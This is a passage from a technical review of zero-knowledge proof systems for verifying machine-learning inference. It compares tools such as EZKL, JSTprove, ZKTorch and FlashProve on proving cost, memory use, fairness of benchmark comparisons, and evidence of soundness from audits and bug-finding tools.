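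Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested five versions of MobileNet-v2, an image network, with between 415,000 and 3.5 million weights. Proving took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds for all of them, in one run each. They explain that EZKL chose the same number of table rows for every version. That seems incomplete, because the largest version does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. With the same number of rows, the extra work should require more columns, which also take time to prove. The test shows that the coordination software can handle larger models, but it is weak evidence about how EZKL's proving time grows with model size.

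Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested proving only a random sample of answers. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, the credit network took an average of 4.8 microseconds per answer, about the same as running the model without proofs. But the test had only three runs of 300 inputs each, and a single proof would have raised the average to roughly 800 microseconds, so the test can't have included any proofs. They recommend sampling for busy services and full proofs for audits of individual decisions, which is reasonable advice, but the 4.8-microsecond average doesn't support it.

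The choice of cryptography also needs revisiting. In the credit example, the risk that a large quantum computer could break EZKL's proofs is treated as acceptable because the bank needs them for only five to ten years. But the December 2026 warning about the BN254 curve, which both EZKL and snarkjs use, concerns today's computers. The framework's design would allow a switch to a hash-based back end, but Scaramuzza and colleagues did not test one.

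The credit audit is an illustration that involved no real bank or regulator. Scaramuzza and colleagues show that the software can run such an audit, but not that a regulator would accept the result, and they leave industry trials to future work.

### Linking proofs across a whole pipeline

A proof of inference begins with finished weights, but an auditor may also want to know where those weights came from. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, propose a chain of proofs covering six stages:

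1. checking that the raw data is authentic
2. selecting and processing the data
3. training the model
4. evaluating it, for example with the proofs of benchmark results described earlier
5. using it to answer queries
6. removing the influence of particular training data when someone requests it

Commitments can connect a proof of training to a later proof of inference. The training proof could contain a commitment to the dataset and another to the finished weights. If the inference proof contains the same commitment to the weights, a customer can trace the answer back to the dataset without seeing the dataset or the weights. The commitments match only if both tools quantize the weights and commit to them in the same way. Otherwise, a further proof has to show that the two commitments refer to the same model.

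When Balan and colleagues wrote in March 2025, nobody had built the complete chain. Data processing was the weakest part because no existing pipeline made it fully verifiable. For example, a camera can sign a photo, but cropping the photo invalidates the signature. Some systems can prove that an edited image came from a signed original, but training datasets go through many other kinds of processing.

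Training proofs existed only for limited models and could be expensive. Balan and colleagues cite costs for one system, ZKAudit, ranging from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for an audit of how the model would have differed with other training data. Training proofs also reveal the training procedure, because the circuit encodes it. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue a certificate. The developer could then keep the procedure secret, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

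There was also no general standard for distributing proofs, except within particular systems such as some blockchains. An auditor would have to collect files in several formats and work out how they fit together. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) found in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that most research covered inference, with much less on data processing and training. They described complete pipelines as "still largely conceptual", and the later ZKMLOps software implements only the inference stage.

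## Benchmarks on small networks

Gold and colleagues tested JSTprove on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 36 GB of memory. They used the two series of small image networks whose file sizes appear above. One series varies in the number of convolutional layers and the other in image size. They ran each network three times and averaged the time and peak memory of each command.

| Network | Compile | Witness | Prove | Verify |
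|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 56 pixels | 233 s, 24.2 GB | 6.8 s, 5.1 GB | 14.7 s, 7.0 GB | 9.3 s, 5.2 GB |
| 16 layers, 56 pixels | 603 s, 26.5 GB | 10.5 s, 7.4 GB | 16.8 s, 8.2 GB | 11.1 s, 6.6 GB |
| 5 layers, 28 pixels | 61 s, 11.7 GB | 2.1 s, 2.0 GB | 5.2 s, 3.7 GB | 3.8 s, 2.8 GB |
| 5 layers, 56 pixels | 707 s, 25.5 GB | 7.7 s, 5.8 GB | 15.1 s, 7.3 GB | 9.8 s, 5.4 GB |
| 5 layers, 84 pixels | 2,657 s, 27.8 GB | 16.9 s, 12.3 GB | 26.8 s, 13.7 GB | 16.0 s, 10.7 GB |
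| 5 layers, 112 pixels | Ran out of memory | – | – | – |

Fourteen extra layers made compilation 2.6 times longer but added only about two seconds each to proving and verifying. Increasing the image size from 28 to 84 pixels had a much larger effect, multiplying compilation time by 43 and proving time by 5. A developer compiles each model only once, so 44 minutes may be acceptable, but the memory failure at 112 pixels rules that network out on this laptop.

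The compilation times are noisy. The 10-layer network took 1,075 seconds to compile, while the 9- and 11-layer networks took 354 and 416. Gold and colleagues suspect overheating or competition from other programs, but there may be more noise than they flagged. Both series include a network with five convolutional layers and 56-pixel images. The two versions differ only in the fully connected part, which appears from the weight counts to be twice as wide in one of them. Their circuit files differ in size by 2%, yet one took 278 seconds to compile and the other 707. The proving times look far more dependable, at 15.2 and 15.1 seconds for the same two networks.

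### Predicting the cost

An engineer choosing hardware can't reliably estimate proving time from the number of weights, which was also a poor guide to circuit size. The one-layer network has 1.6 million weights and took 13.9 seconds to prove, while the 16-layer network has about a quarter as many weights and took 16.8 seconds.

Gold and colleagues recommend a measure called total cost, which ECC calculates from the finished circuit:

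total cost = n_inputs · C_input + n_gates · C_gate + n_mul · C_mul + n_add · C_add + n_const · C_const

Each n is a count of inputs, gates, multiplications, additions or constants, and each C is a fixed coefficient that ECC assigns to that item. Total cost works better because it counts the operations in the circuit, including those from range checks and reusing weights. It correctly ranks the 16-layer network above the one-layer network. In the series with different depths, linear fits against total cost explained more than 80% of the variation in time and memory, apart from the two outliers that Gold and colleagues identified.

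They conclude that total cost is a reliable predictor across architectures, but their figures don't fully support this. From 2 to 16 layers, total cost rises by only 0.8%, although the circuit has 63% more additions and 42% more multiplications. Most of the total must therefore come from terms that barely change with depth. In the series with different image sizes, each additional billion units of total cost added about 1.3 seconds of proving time. At that rate, the 14 extra layers should have added a tenth of a second, but they added two seconds. A line fitted to one series therefore gives bad predictions for the other.

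ECC reports total cost only after it has built the circuit, so engineers can't use the figure to predict whether compilation will run out of memory. Compiling a few smaller versions of the same network and extrapolating is probably safer than relying on either measure alone.

### When checking is slower than running the model

Judging by its layer sizes, the 16-layer network needs about ten million multiplications to process an image, which takes a laptop a few milliseconds. Verifying the proof took 11 seconds and 6.6 GB. Anyone who has the model and the input is better off running the quantized model and comparing the answers.

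Such a proof is worth producing only when the checker can't rerun the model, usually because the weights or the input are secret. JSTprove's documented verify command suits that case poorly because it needs the circuit and witness files. The Expander back end may also be part of the reason verification is slow. Xia and colleagues used Expander directly on one block of a transformer and found that verification took 26% to 43% as long as proving.

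Many other tools verify small models faster. *Bionetta* reports that a proof from its own ZKML compiler for LeNet-5, a classic network for reading handwritten digits, took 0.013 seconds to verify. That may still be slower than running LeNet-5, but a customer without the weights would hardly notice the delay.

### How much the safety checks cost

JSTprove's circuit statistics give a rough idea of how much of a circuit consists of range checks. Each extra convolutional layer in the 56-pixel series outputs 3,136 values and adds 166,208 constraints, which is exactly 53 per value. This fits a circuit that rescales each output once and then checks its binary digits, at one constraint per digit. Nearly all the constraints in these layers would then be safety checks. (Gold and colleagues describe a range check for every product in a matrix multiplication. Each output here sums 144 products, so 53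 constraints would be too few for that.)

Most of these checks are necessary, but some repeat what the rest of the circuit already guarantees, because a compiler usually builds each operation from a template that has to be safe on its own. For example, if one layer's template limits its output to between 0 and 1,000 and the next layer's limits the same value to between 0 and 500, the first limit is unnecessary.

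Xue and colleagues built a tool that finds and removes such checks from EZKL and ZKML circuits. The difficulty is that two checks can each be redundant without both being removable. Suppose a circuit requires that

x + y = 10, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ y ≤ 10

The equation and the limits on y imply the limits on x, so the limits on x can be removed. The limits on y could be removed instead, for the same reason. But if both are removed, a prover can use x = −5 and y = 15, which the original circuit would have rejected.

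The tool avoids this mistake by keeping track of its reasons:

1. It works out what the constraints imply about each value, such as its lower and upper limits or some of its binary digits. It repeats this across the whole circuit until it learns nothing new. If a calculation might wrap around the prime, the tool draws no conclusion from it.
2. It records which constraints and earlier facts led to each conclusion.
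3. It considers the redundant-looking checks one at a time. It removes a check only if everything the check enforced still follows from the remaining constraints, without circular reasoning.

In the example, the tool would remove the limits on x and then keep the limits on y, because the only other argument for the limits on y relied on the limits on x.

Xue and colleagues proved that the reduced circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original, so no new false proofs become possible. They also formalized the argument in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to check a certificate for each set of removals. The guarantee covers the types of constraint they modeled, and the tool leaves other types unchanged. The guarantee is also relative to the original circuit, so if the compiler omitted a necessary check, the reduced circuit will lack it too.

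The tests covered 13 combinations of model and compiler on a server with an AMD EPYC 9754 processor and 768 GB of memory. On average, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4%. Only the circuit changed in each comparison. The savings varied widely, as these examples show. The times are processor time, which can be longer than the actual wait on a machine with many cores.

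| Model and compiler | Constraints removed | Original proving time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, EZKL | 15.9% | 298 s | 32.0% |
| LeNet-5, ZKML | 31.7% | 994 s | 41.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 (images), EZKL | 22.8% | 9,545 s | 4.1% |
| BERT-tiny (text), EZKL | 24.9% | 4,783 s | 72.8% |

The number of constraints is also an unreliable predictor of proving time. MobileNet-v2 and BERT-tiny lost similar shares of their constraints, but only BERT-tiny became much faster to prove. Both compilers use Halo2, whose prover commits to each column of the circuit's table as a whole, so removing a constraint saves little time unless an entire column or type of lookup disappears with it. BERT-tiny lost 38% of its columns for private values.

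The analysis can be slow, taking 2.9 hours for a circuit with 38.4 million constraints, but a developer runs it only once per model. For a circuit with 116 constraints, a general-purpose logic solver took 11.4 hours to find the same removals that the new tool found in 0.06 seconds. Five existing tools for simplifying or analyzing circuits removed at most 0.4% of the constraints in Xue and colleagues' tests, because they don't check what the other constraints imply.

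The 33.4% saving covers only the checks that turned out to be unnecessary. The necessary checks still take time, so safety checks as a whole account for more than 33.4% of the time.

### Which comparisons between tools are fair

Papers on new tools usually include a comparison with an older one, but not always on the same machine or for the same claim.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Proving time | Like for like? |
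|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanjaya and colleagues | 192-core server, 756 GB | VGG16 (images) | zkComposer 20.6 s, zkCNN 67.0 s | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | 64-thread server, 4 TB | GPT-2 | ZKTorch 599 s, ZKML 3,601 s | Same model and hardware |
| *Bionetta* | 16-thread server, 350 GB | LeNet-5 | Bionetta 3.75 s, EZKL 535 s | Same hardware, but Bionetta needs public weights |
| *Jolt Atlas* | MacBook Pro M3, 16 GB | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | Jolt Atlas 14 s, EZKL 237 s | No, the EZKL time comes from EZKL's blog |

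The zkComposer comparison is the cleanest because it changes only how the proof is divided. Sanjaya and colleagues kept zkCNN's circuits and commitment scheme and gave both versions 192 threads. Splitting VGG16 into five parts made proving 3.25 times faster but increased peak memory from 9.6 to 17.1 GB and tripled the proof size to about 1 MB. The GPT-2 memory saving mentioned earlier comes from making the partial proofs one after another, so a user can't expect the lowest memory use and the highest speed together.

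Bionetta's advantage comes largely from proving a different statement, in which the weights are public. It builds them into the circuit as constants, so matrix products with them need no extra constraints in the type of circuit it uses. Proving ResNet18, a larger image network, took 14 seconds this way, and Bionetta's developers estimate that it would take about 270 seconds if the weights were ordinary circuit values. The design suits a user who wants to run a public model on a private photo, but not a company that wants to keep its weights secret. An iPhone 14 Pro generated a proof for MobileNetV2 in 23 seconds.

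The same tests included zkCNN, which proved LeNet-5 in 1.05 seconds, while ZKML took 185 seconds. Research provers designed for one kind of network can be far faster than general compilers. But zkCNN couldn't handle ResNet18 or MobileNetV2, and an engineer would have to write the missing parts.

The 17-fold speedup that *Jolt Atlas* reports over EZKL is harder to interpret. The EZKL figure comes from an unspecified machine, and other EZKL results for small language models differ greatly. South and colleagues tested a small language model with about as many weights, and proving it took nearly twelve times as long as the figure in EZKL's blog. Jolt Atlas is probably faster, especially since EZKL also needed more than 400 seconds to make its keys, but these numbers don't show by how much.

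Studies that compare two tools on the same machine can still give opposite results about which is faster. On LeNet-5, Bionetta's developers found ZKML almost three times as fast as EZKL, while Xue and colleagues found EZKL more than three times as fast as ZKML. Xue and colleagues ran both tools' circuits with a different version of Halo2 and counted processor time, which may explain part of the disagreement. Reported verification times also differ widely. Bionetta's developers measured 1.45 seconds for zkCNN on a reduced VGG11, while Sanjaya and colleagues measured 0.0023 seconds on the larger VGG16. Hardware alone can't explain a difference of more than 600 times, so the two groups probably timed different parts of verification.

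EZKL's proof sizes also vary widely. Its proofs were as small as 7.9 KB in Xue and colleagues' tests, but *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on proofs for language models, reports more than 14 MB at a model width of 512. Figures for EZKL's proof size or speed mean little without the model and settings.

ZKTorch has the widest range of results for medium-sized models. On their 64-thread server, Chen and colleagues measured the following times.

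| Model | Weights | Prove | Verify | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNT (speech) | 120 million | 19 s | 1.1 s | 59 KB |
| BERT, one token | 110 million | 880 s | 27 s | 4.9 MB |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25.6 million | 6,271 s | 63 s | 85 KB |
| 3D-UNet (medical scans) | 19 million | 568,543 s | 14,406 s | 1.4 MB |

The smallest model here took by far the longest, six and a half days to prove and four hours to verify. It processes a three-dimensional scan with about two million points, so it uses its weights many times. ResNet-50 also took longer than one token of a language model with 7 billion weights.

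Much of ZKTorch's speed comes from its compiler, which replaces common groups of operations with equivalents that take less work to prove. When Chen and colleagues switched this off, the proving time for ResNet-50 rose from 6,271 to 30,351 seconds and the proof grew from 85 KB to 200 MB. In a separate test, they combined the small proofs one at a time instead of in parallel, which doubled the proving time. Each test changed only one part of the system, so these results are better evidence for the design than a comparison with another tool.

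### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues used existing timers or added their own to find which steps take longest in several provers. They sorted the work into categories such as witness generation, sumchecks, lookups, commitments and commitment openings. They compared the share of time spent in each category instead of ranking the tools, because the tools differ in quantization and security level.

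No single step dominated everywhere:

| Prover | Workload | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | One transformer block | Sumchecks, 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | One fully connected block | Commitments, 56% |
| zkLLM | 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments, 36% |
| zkLLM | Same model, 2,048 tokens | Generating the witness, 44% |

These shares limit how much a speedup in any one step can shorten proving time. Making and opening commitments took at most 5.5% of the time in Expander, so hardware that made both instantaneous would make proving only about 6% faster. Instantaneous commitments would make proving the ZKTorch block about 2.3 times faster. Many of the hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed mainly accelerate operations used in commitments. Only three of the twenty reported a test on a machine learning model or circuit.

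Switching to a hash-based commitment scheme for the Expander block reduced proving time from about 14 to 9 seconds and verification time from about 6 to 2.4 seconds, but made the proof seven times larger. Both versions ran on the same machine, but the hash-based one also used a smaller prime for its arithmetic, which probably accounts for some of the speedup.

Xia and colleagues also tried four optimizations to zkLLM's code. Some steps became faster and others slower, and the total time fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. One change, a well-known shortcut for adding many elliptic-curve points, made little difference to the large openings and slowed the small ones by a third, because its fixed overhead exceeds the time it saves on small sums.

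Memory was a harder limit than data movement, which took at most 8% of the time where it was measured. DeepProve's RAM use on a 270-million-parameter model grew from 60 GB with 64 tokens to 260 GB with 1,024. The largest ZKTorch block that could be verified needed 48 GB. JSTprove slowed down on the laptop as the images grew, then failed at 112 pixels because it ran out of memory.

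## Benchmarks on large language models

General compilers run short of memory or time on most language models, so the fast results come mainly from systems designed for transformers. In 2024, zkLLM took about 15 minutes to prove an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model, according to the survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a time of about 25 seconds for GPT-2, which is roughly a hundred times smaller. zkGPT was therefore slower relative to model size, although the two tests probably differed in hardware and text length.

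zkPyTorch's developers reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, on one processor core. At that speed a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis of published figures from August 2026, works out. The estimate assumes that every token takes equally long, and the zkPyTorch paper doesn't describe its experimental setup, so the figure is only a rough guide.

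NanoZK proves each layer separately. Its attention step took 0.9 seconds to prove at a model width of 16 and 184 seconds at a width of 256, so proving time grew roughly with the square of the width. NanoZK reports measurements for whole transformer blocks only up to a width of 128, and projects about 68 seconds per block at 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2. That model has 12 blocks, so proving them all would take almost 14 minutes, much longer than with zkGPT.

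Researchers still expected large gains. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, from the group behind ZKTorch, on how much the gap between proving and running a model had narrowed in two years, and describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) describes a design based on the BLAKE2 hash function that runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each inference. The design uses no elliptic curves, so the weakness in the BN254 curve doesn't affect it.

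The provider first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes on one Nvidia H100 data-center GPU and leaves the provider with about 2.15 GB of data to keep for later proofs. Each customer downloads the commitment and two supporting proofs once, about 6.5 MB in total.

One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The limit probably exists because each proof opens the committed data at some positions, which eventually uses up the randomness that hides the weights. Making that many proofs would take one GPU almost five years, but about 1,700 GPUs could do it in a day, so a large service that proved every request would have to renew its commitments often.

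For each request, the provider then records the computation, including the matrix products, the rounding and the functions applied between those products. The proof shows that these steps used the committed weights and produced the stated output. It hides the weights and intermediate values, but not the model's architecture.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each of these layers has one expert that every token uses and 128 others. A small component called the router scores the 128 and picks one for each token. A token therefore uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, or 4%.

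FlashProve's record contains only the experts that ran, so the proving work scales with the 17 billion active parameters. On its own, leaving out the other experts would let a provider cheat by sending every token to whichever expert suited it, so the proof must also show that the router chose correctly. The proof hides which expert ran, because an outsider could learn something about the router's weights from a long list of these choices.

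Maverick's inactive experts still take up memory. Its weights occupy about 232 GB even at 4 bits each, but the H100 has only 80 GB. FlashProve therefore keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU one segment at a time. The GPU does the computation and cryptographic encoding for each segment, then frees the memory for the next. The whole process needs one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of main memory.

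That is a large improvement on earlier tools. DeepProve needed a similar amount of main memory for a model about 1,500 times smaller and a text of the same length.

### Proving after the reply

Like DeepProve, FlashProve waits until the reply is finished and then processes all the tokens together. Servers already process the customer's prompt this way, in a step called prefill. The provider can answer immediately and generate the proof later on separate hardware.

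The separate hardware can also prove several requests at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives speeds from the project's performance guide for three batch sizes, with 1,024 tokens per request. The times in the third column are calculated from these speeds.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
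| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

These times fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. The fixed time presumably includes work that the requests in a batch can share, such as sending the weights through the GPU and checking them against the commitment. A batch of 64 should then take a little over 500 seconds, which is close to the measured time.

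If the pattern holds, larger batches can't help much more, because even an enormous batch would need 7 seconds per request, or about 145 tokens per second. Larger batches also make customers wait longer for their proofs, and the guide warns that batches of 64 are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

The delay also matters for security. A customer may act on a malicious reply before finding out that no proof is coming. If an intruder uses the replies to smuggle out secrets, a later check will expose the tampering but can't recover the secrets.

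### The cost of one request

Take one request with 1,024 tokens, about 750 words of English including the prompt.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Processing the tokens without a proof | 0.10 to 0.13 seconds of GPU time |
| Proving the request in a batch of 24 | about 9.3 seconds of GPU time |
| Proving the request alone | about 58 seconds of GPU time |
| Downloading the proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking the proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

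The first row is derived from Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with vLLM, a standard program for serving language models. In the comparison, vLLM ran Maverick on eight H100s with 8-bit floating-point numbers. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per request as vLLM did, and about 94 times as much when vLLM was under the heaviest load tested.

Both ratios apply to batches of 24. A provider who proves a single request immediately uses about 450 times the GPU time of vLLM at the lighter load. Both ratios also compare proving only with prefill. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), the most detailed news report on the measurements, makes this clear, but several other reports compare FlashProve with ordinary inference. Generating a token normally takes more GPU time than reading one, so the ratio for a whole request with a short prompt and a long reply should be lower.

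If an H100 costs $3 an hour, proving one request costs about 0.8 cents in a batch and 5 cents alone, while prefill costs about a hundredth of a cent. A provider who proved every request would need dozens of GPUs for each one it now uses for prefill.

Proving only a random sample of requests would take much less computation. Proving one request in a hundred would add 72% to 94% to the GPU time for prefill. As with the challenges that South and colleagues proposed, a small sample can miss occasional substitutions. The customer would also have to choose the sample after the replies arrive, or the provider could behave well only on the requests it expects to prove.

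Checking a proof is only a little faster on 24 threads than on one, so most of the work apparently doesn't run in parallel. If memory allows, a 24-core machine could check 24 proofs in about 21 seconds by running one on each thread, instead of taking almost seven minutes to check them one after another.

The proof is several thousand times larger than the roughly 4 KB of text it covers. That is tolerable for a single legal or medical question, but a chatbot that answers a million requests a day would have to send almost 19 terabytes of proofs.

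### Which tokens a proof covers

The headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checks only the first output token, showing that the committed model gave it the highest score. This test checks one output token per 9.3 seconds of GPU time.

A proof like those in the main test would cover only one token of a reply. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris", followed by a period. The model scores every possible next token at each position, and the proof would establish that "Paris" scored highest after "is". It wouldn't cover the period, so an intruder could replace everything after "Paris" and the proof would still pass.

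The team also tested proofs that check every token of the reply. In the example, such a proof would show that "Paris" scored highest after "is" and the period scored highest after "Paris". The proving time didn't measurably change, which makes sense because the computation already produces scores at every position and the proof only has to compare a few more of them.

This test ran at about 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the checked reply tokens. The replies must therefore have made up a little over a third of each request, or about 360 tokens. A customer who wants protection against tampering needs this kind of proof, and 39.1 tokens per second is the more relevant speed for a reply of that length.

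The prompt and reply together must fit into 1,024 tokens. Many real requests are longer, especially when they include documents or code. Anthropic suggests that a developer could one day prove that a model had examined a software update for at least a million tokens without finding a vulnerability. At the present limit, this would take at least 977 proofs, totaling about 18 GB and requiring roughly 2.5 hours of GPU time. But the model could consider only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the proofs would cover many short examinations of the code instead of one long one.

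A reply that includes a second-ranked token would fail a check for the highest score, so the provider has to choose the top-scoring token every time, unless the proof also covers the random choice and its committed seed.

Finally, the proof covers an integer version of the model, which the team made from publicly available 4-bit weights. If a provider serves a floating-point version, the near-ties that Song warns about could lead the two versions to choose different tokens, and even one disagreement in a 360-token reply makes the reply unprovable. If the versions agreed on 99.9% of tokens and the disagreements were independent, about 30% of such replies could not be proved.

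Some of Anthropic's proposed uses need more than a proof of inference. For example, Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A company could submit proofs that its chips were answering requests, but these wouldn't show that it had no other chips training a new model.

### Comparison with VerInf and Attestable

Only one earlier system, an open-source project called VerInf, had proved inference for Maverick. Attestable, a start-up, is a closer rival in speed, but its figures are for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google.

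| | VerInf | Attestable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Hardware | One DGX Spark | One H100 | One H100 |
| Longest text | 1,000 tokens in the test | 16,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 110 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 18.78 MB |
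| Checking time | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| Public code | Yes | None as of August 12, 2026 | Yes |

FlashProve is more than 5,500 times as fast as VerInf, but not all of that difference comes from better cryptography. Some comes from hardware, since the DGX Spark is a desktop computer and much slower than an H100. FlashProve also shares work among 24 requests, and on a single request it is only about 900 times as fast. Its proof is about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's, a difference that doesn't depend on the hardware. VerInf's verifier took longer than its prover.

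The speed gap between Attestable and FlashProve narrows after accounting for model size. If Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, Attestable proves almost twice as much arithmetic per token as FlashProve. Multiplying speed by the number of active parameters gives about 1.6 to 2.4 trillion per second for Attestable and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve. Attestable's proofs are less than half the size of FlashProve's and take under a second to check.

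Attestable reached 77 tokens per second on four texts of about 4,000 tokens each, but only 53 on a single text of about 16,000. The total number of tokens was roughly the same, so the longer text probably caused most of the 31% slowdown. Attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. FlashProve would probably slow down too if its limit rose to 16,000 tokens. Even Attestable's limit is only a sixteenth of the 256,000 tokens that Gemma 4 31B can normally process.

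Attestable's method may follow the original model more closely. The company says it proves the nonlinear operations in floating point and uses integers only for matrix products. Yoon and colleagues found that approximating those nonlinear operations with lookup tables was very damaging, so avoiding the tables could remove a major source of error. However, noze found that the company's website describes the method inconsistently. One passage says that "almost all" operations use floating point, which can't be true of the arithmetic as a whole if matrix products use integers, since they make up most of it.

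The larger difference is that outsiders can examine FlashProve. When Attestable published these figures, which it called alpha results, it had not named its proof system. It claims 100 bits of security, while FlashProve's target is 128. Checking such a claim for a hash-based system requires knowing the number of random queries and the amount of redundancy in the encoding, and Attestable had published neither. It also left out the prover's memory use. The reported speeds may well be accurate, but a customer cannot find out whether a cheating prover could pass the check.

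### DeepProve and ZK-DeepSeek

DeepProve works with more models than FlashProve's published tests cover. Like FlashProve, it checks that the chosen token has the highest score. Lagrange Labs advertises verification in milliseconds, which would make DeepProve's proofs much faster to check than FlashProve's.

In the project's introduction, Gailly and colleagues describe the proving time as "sublinear" in the size of the model, meaning that doubling the number of weights less than doubles the time. This may be true of some of the cryptographic steps, but it can't be true of the whole process if the model uses all its weights, because just running the model takes time proportional to their number. An engineer choosing hardware should measure the full time on the intended model.

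ZK-DeepSeek aims at small proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents it as a language model with proofs whose size stays the same however many layers the model has. It needs no trusted setup. Its main technique reduces the number of constraints in a matrix product. For an a × n input and an n × b weight matrix, the ordinary method needs a · n · b multiplications, while ZK-DeepSeek needs a number of constraints proportional to

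an + nb

With 1,024 tokens and a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix, this replaces about 25.6 billion multiplications with about 30 million constraints, times a fixed factor. The reduction resembles that of Freivalds' check. ZK-DeepSeek also generates one proof about each weight matrix and reuses it for later inputs, much as FlashProve reuses its commitment.

A constant proof size would be a clear advantage over FlashProve's 19 MB for customers who check many replies, but it wouldn't necessarily make proving faster. The provider still has to run the model and produce values that satisfy all the constraints, so proving time will grow with the number of layers.

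### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published FlashProve's code and documents under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. The release has three programs:

- the prover, which needs the GPU
- a fast verifier in C++ for everyday use
- a slower reference verifier in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs

The documents include a 114-page description of the protocol and a 23-page technical report. About 95% of the repository, almost 400 MB, is formal proofs in Lean. 杨 reports that Anthropic's model Claude did much of the writing, coding and testing. Maverick's weights are not included, so users have to download them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and accept Meta's license.

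FlashProve is fairly practical for a customer. The verifier runs on an ordinary processor and needs only the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. The customer doesn't need to understand the cryptography, but does need a provider that is willing to make the proofs.

FlashProve is much harder for an engineer to make proofs with than JSTprove or EZKL. It needs more powerful hardware than a laptop, although many companies could rent a suitable machine. The limited choice of models is a bigger obstacle. JSTprove and EZKL compile a circuit from an ONNX file, but none of FlashProve's three programs is a general compiler. An engineer with a different language model would probably have to convert it to integers, adapt the prover to its layers and then establish that the security proofs still apply, which is again specialist work.

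An engineer who only wants to repeat Anthropic's test has an easier task because the model, code and measurements are public. This makes FlashProve useful for research and for testing how proofs might fit into a service.

Anthropic describes the FlashProve release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). A company that relies on it in production should plan to maintain its own copy, including security fixes. It would also need people who can review the prover by hand, because the formal proofs don't cover that program.

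## What audits, bug searches and machine-checked proofs show about the tools

An engineer who can't read a circuit depends on the compiler to generate the correct constraints. If the compiler leaves one out, such as the range check in the earlier example, the verifier can accept a proof of a wrong answer, and nothing in the proof file reveals the problem.

Zero-knowledge makes such a fault even harder to spot, because it hides the intermediate values that would look wrong. Evidence that a tool is sound therefore has to come from examining the tool itself.

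### The EZKL audit

Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025), an entry in the security firm's list of its work, records a cryptography review of EZKL dated March 2025 that took eleven weeks, probably meaning person-weeks. The entry lists no findings or fixes. A review can find anything from untidy code to a way of forging proofs, so the fact that one took place is weak evidence about the tool.

The entry is contradicted by EZKL's *Security* page, which in July 2026 still stated that the tool "has not been audited" and offered no guarantee of its security. The most likely explanation is that nobody updated the page, since other parts of the documentation are also out of date. A company that wants to rely on the review should ask Zkonduit for the full report, the fixes and the version that Trail of Bits examined. EZKL is still changing, and the early 2025 review doesn't cover code added later.

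EZKL's developers acknowledge that an under-constrained circuit could let a false statement pass. They expect compiled circuits to become less prone to this than hand-written ones, which is plausible. A compiler builds every model from the same templates, so correcting a template corrects every circuit compiled with it afterwards. But a faulty ReLU template would affect every model with a ReLU layer.

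The page also has a warning about a problem that no audit of the circuit can address. Neural networks make poor hash functions, because anyone with the model can calculate how to adjust an input to get a chosen output. This makes it easier for someone like the loan applicant in the earlier example to make up data that the model approves.

### Testing with false witnesses

Honest runs pass even when a constraint is missing, so a useful test has to give the tool a wrong witness and check whether the tool rejects it.

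*Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called LIEZZ that does this automatically. It found 13 bugs in Circom, Corset, gnark and Noir, four toolchains that turn programs into circuits. Seven could let a false statement pass, and the other six only made the tools crash or reject valid runs.

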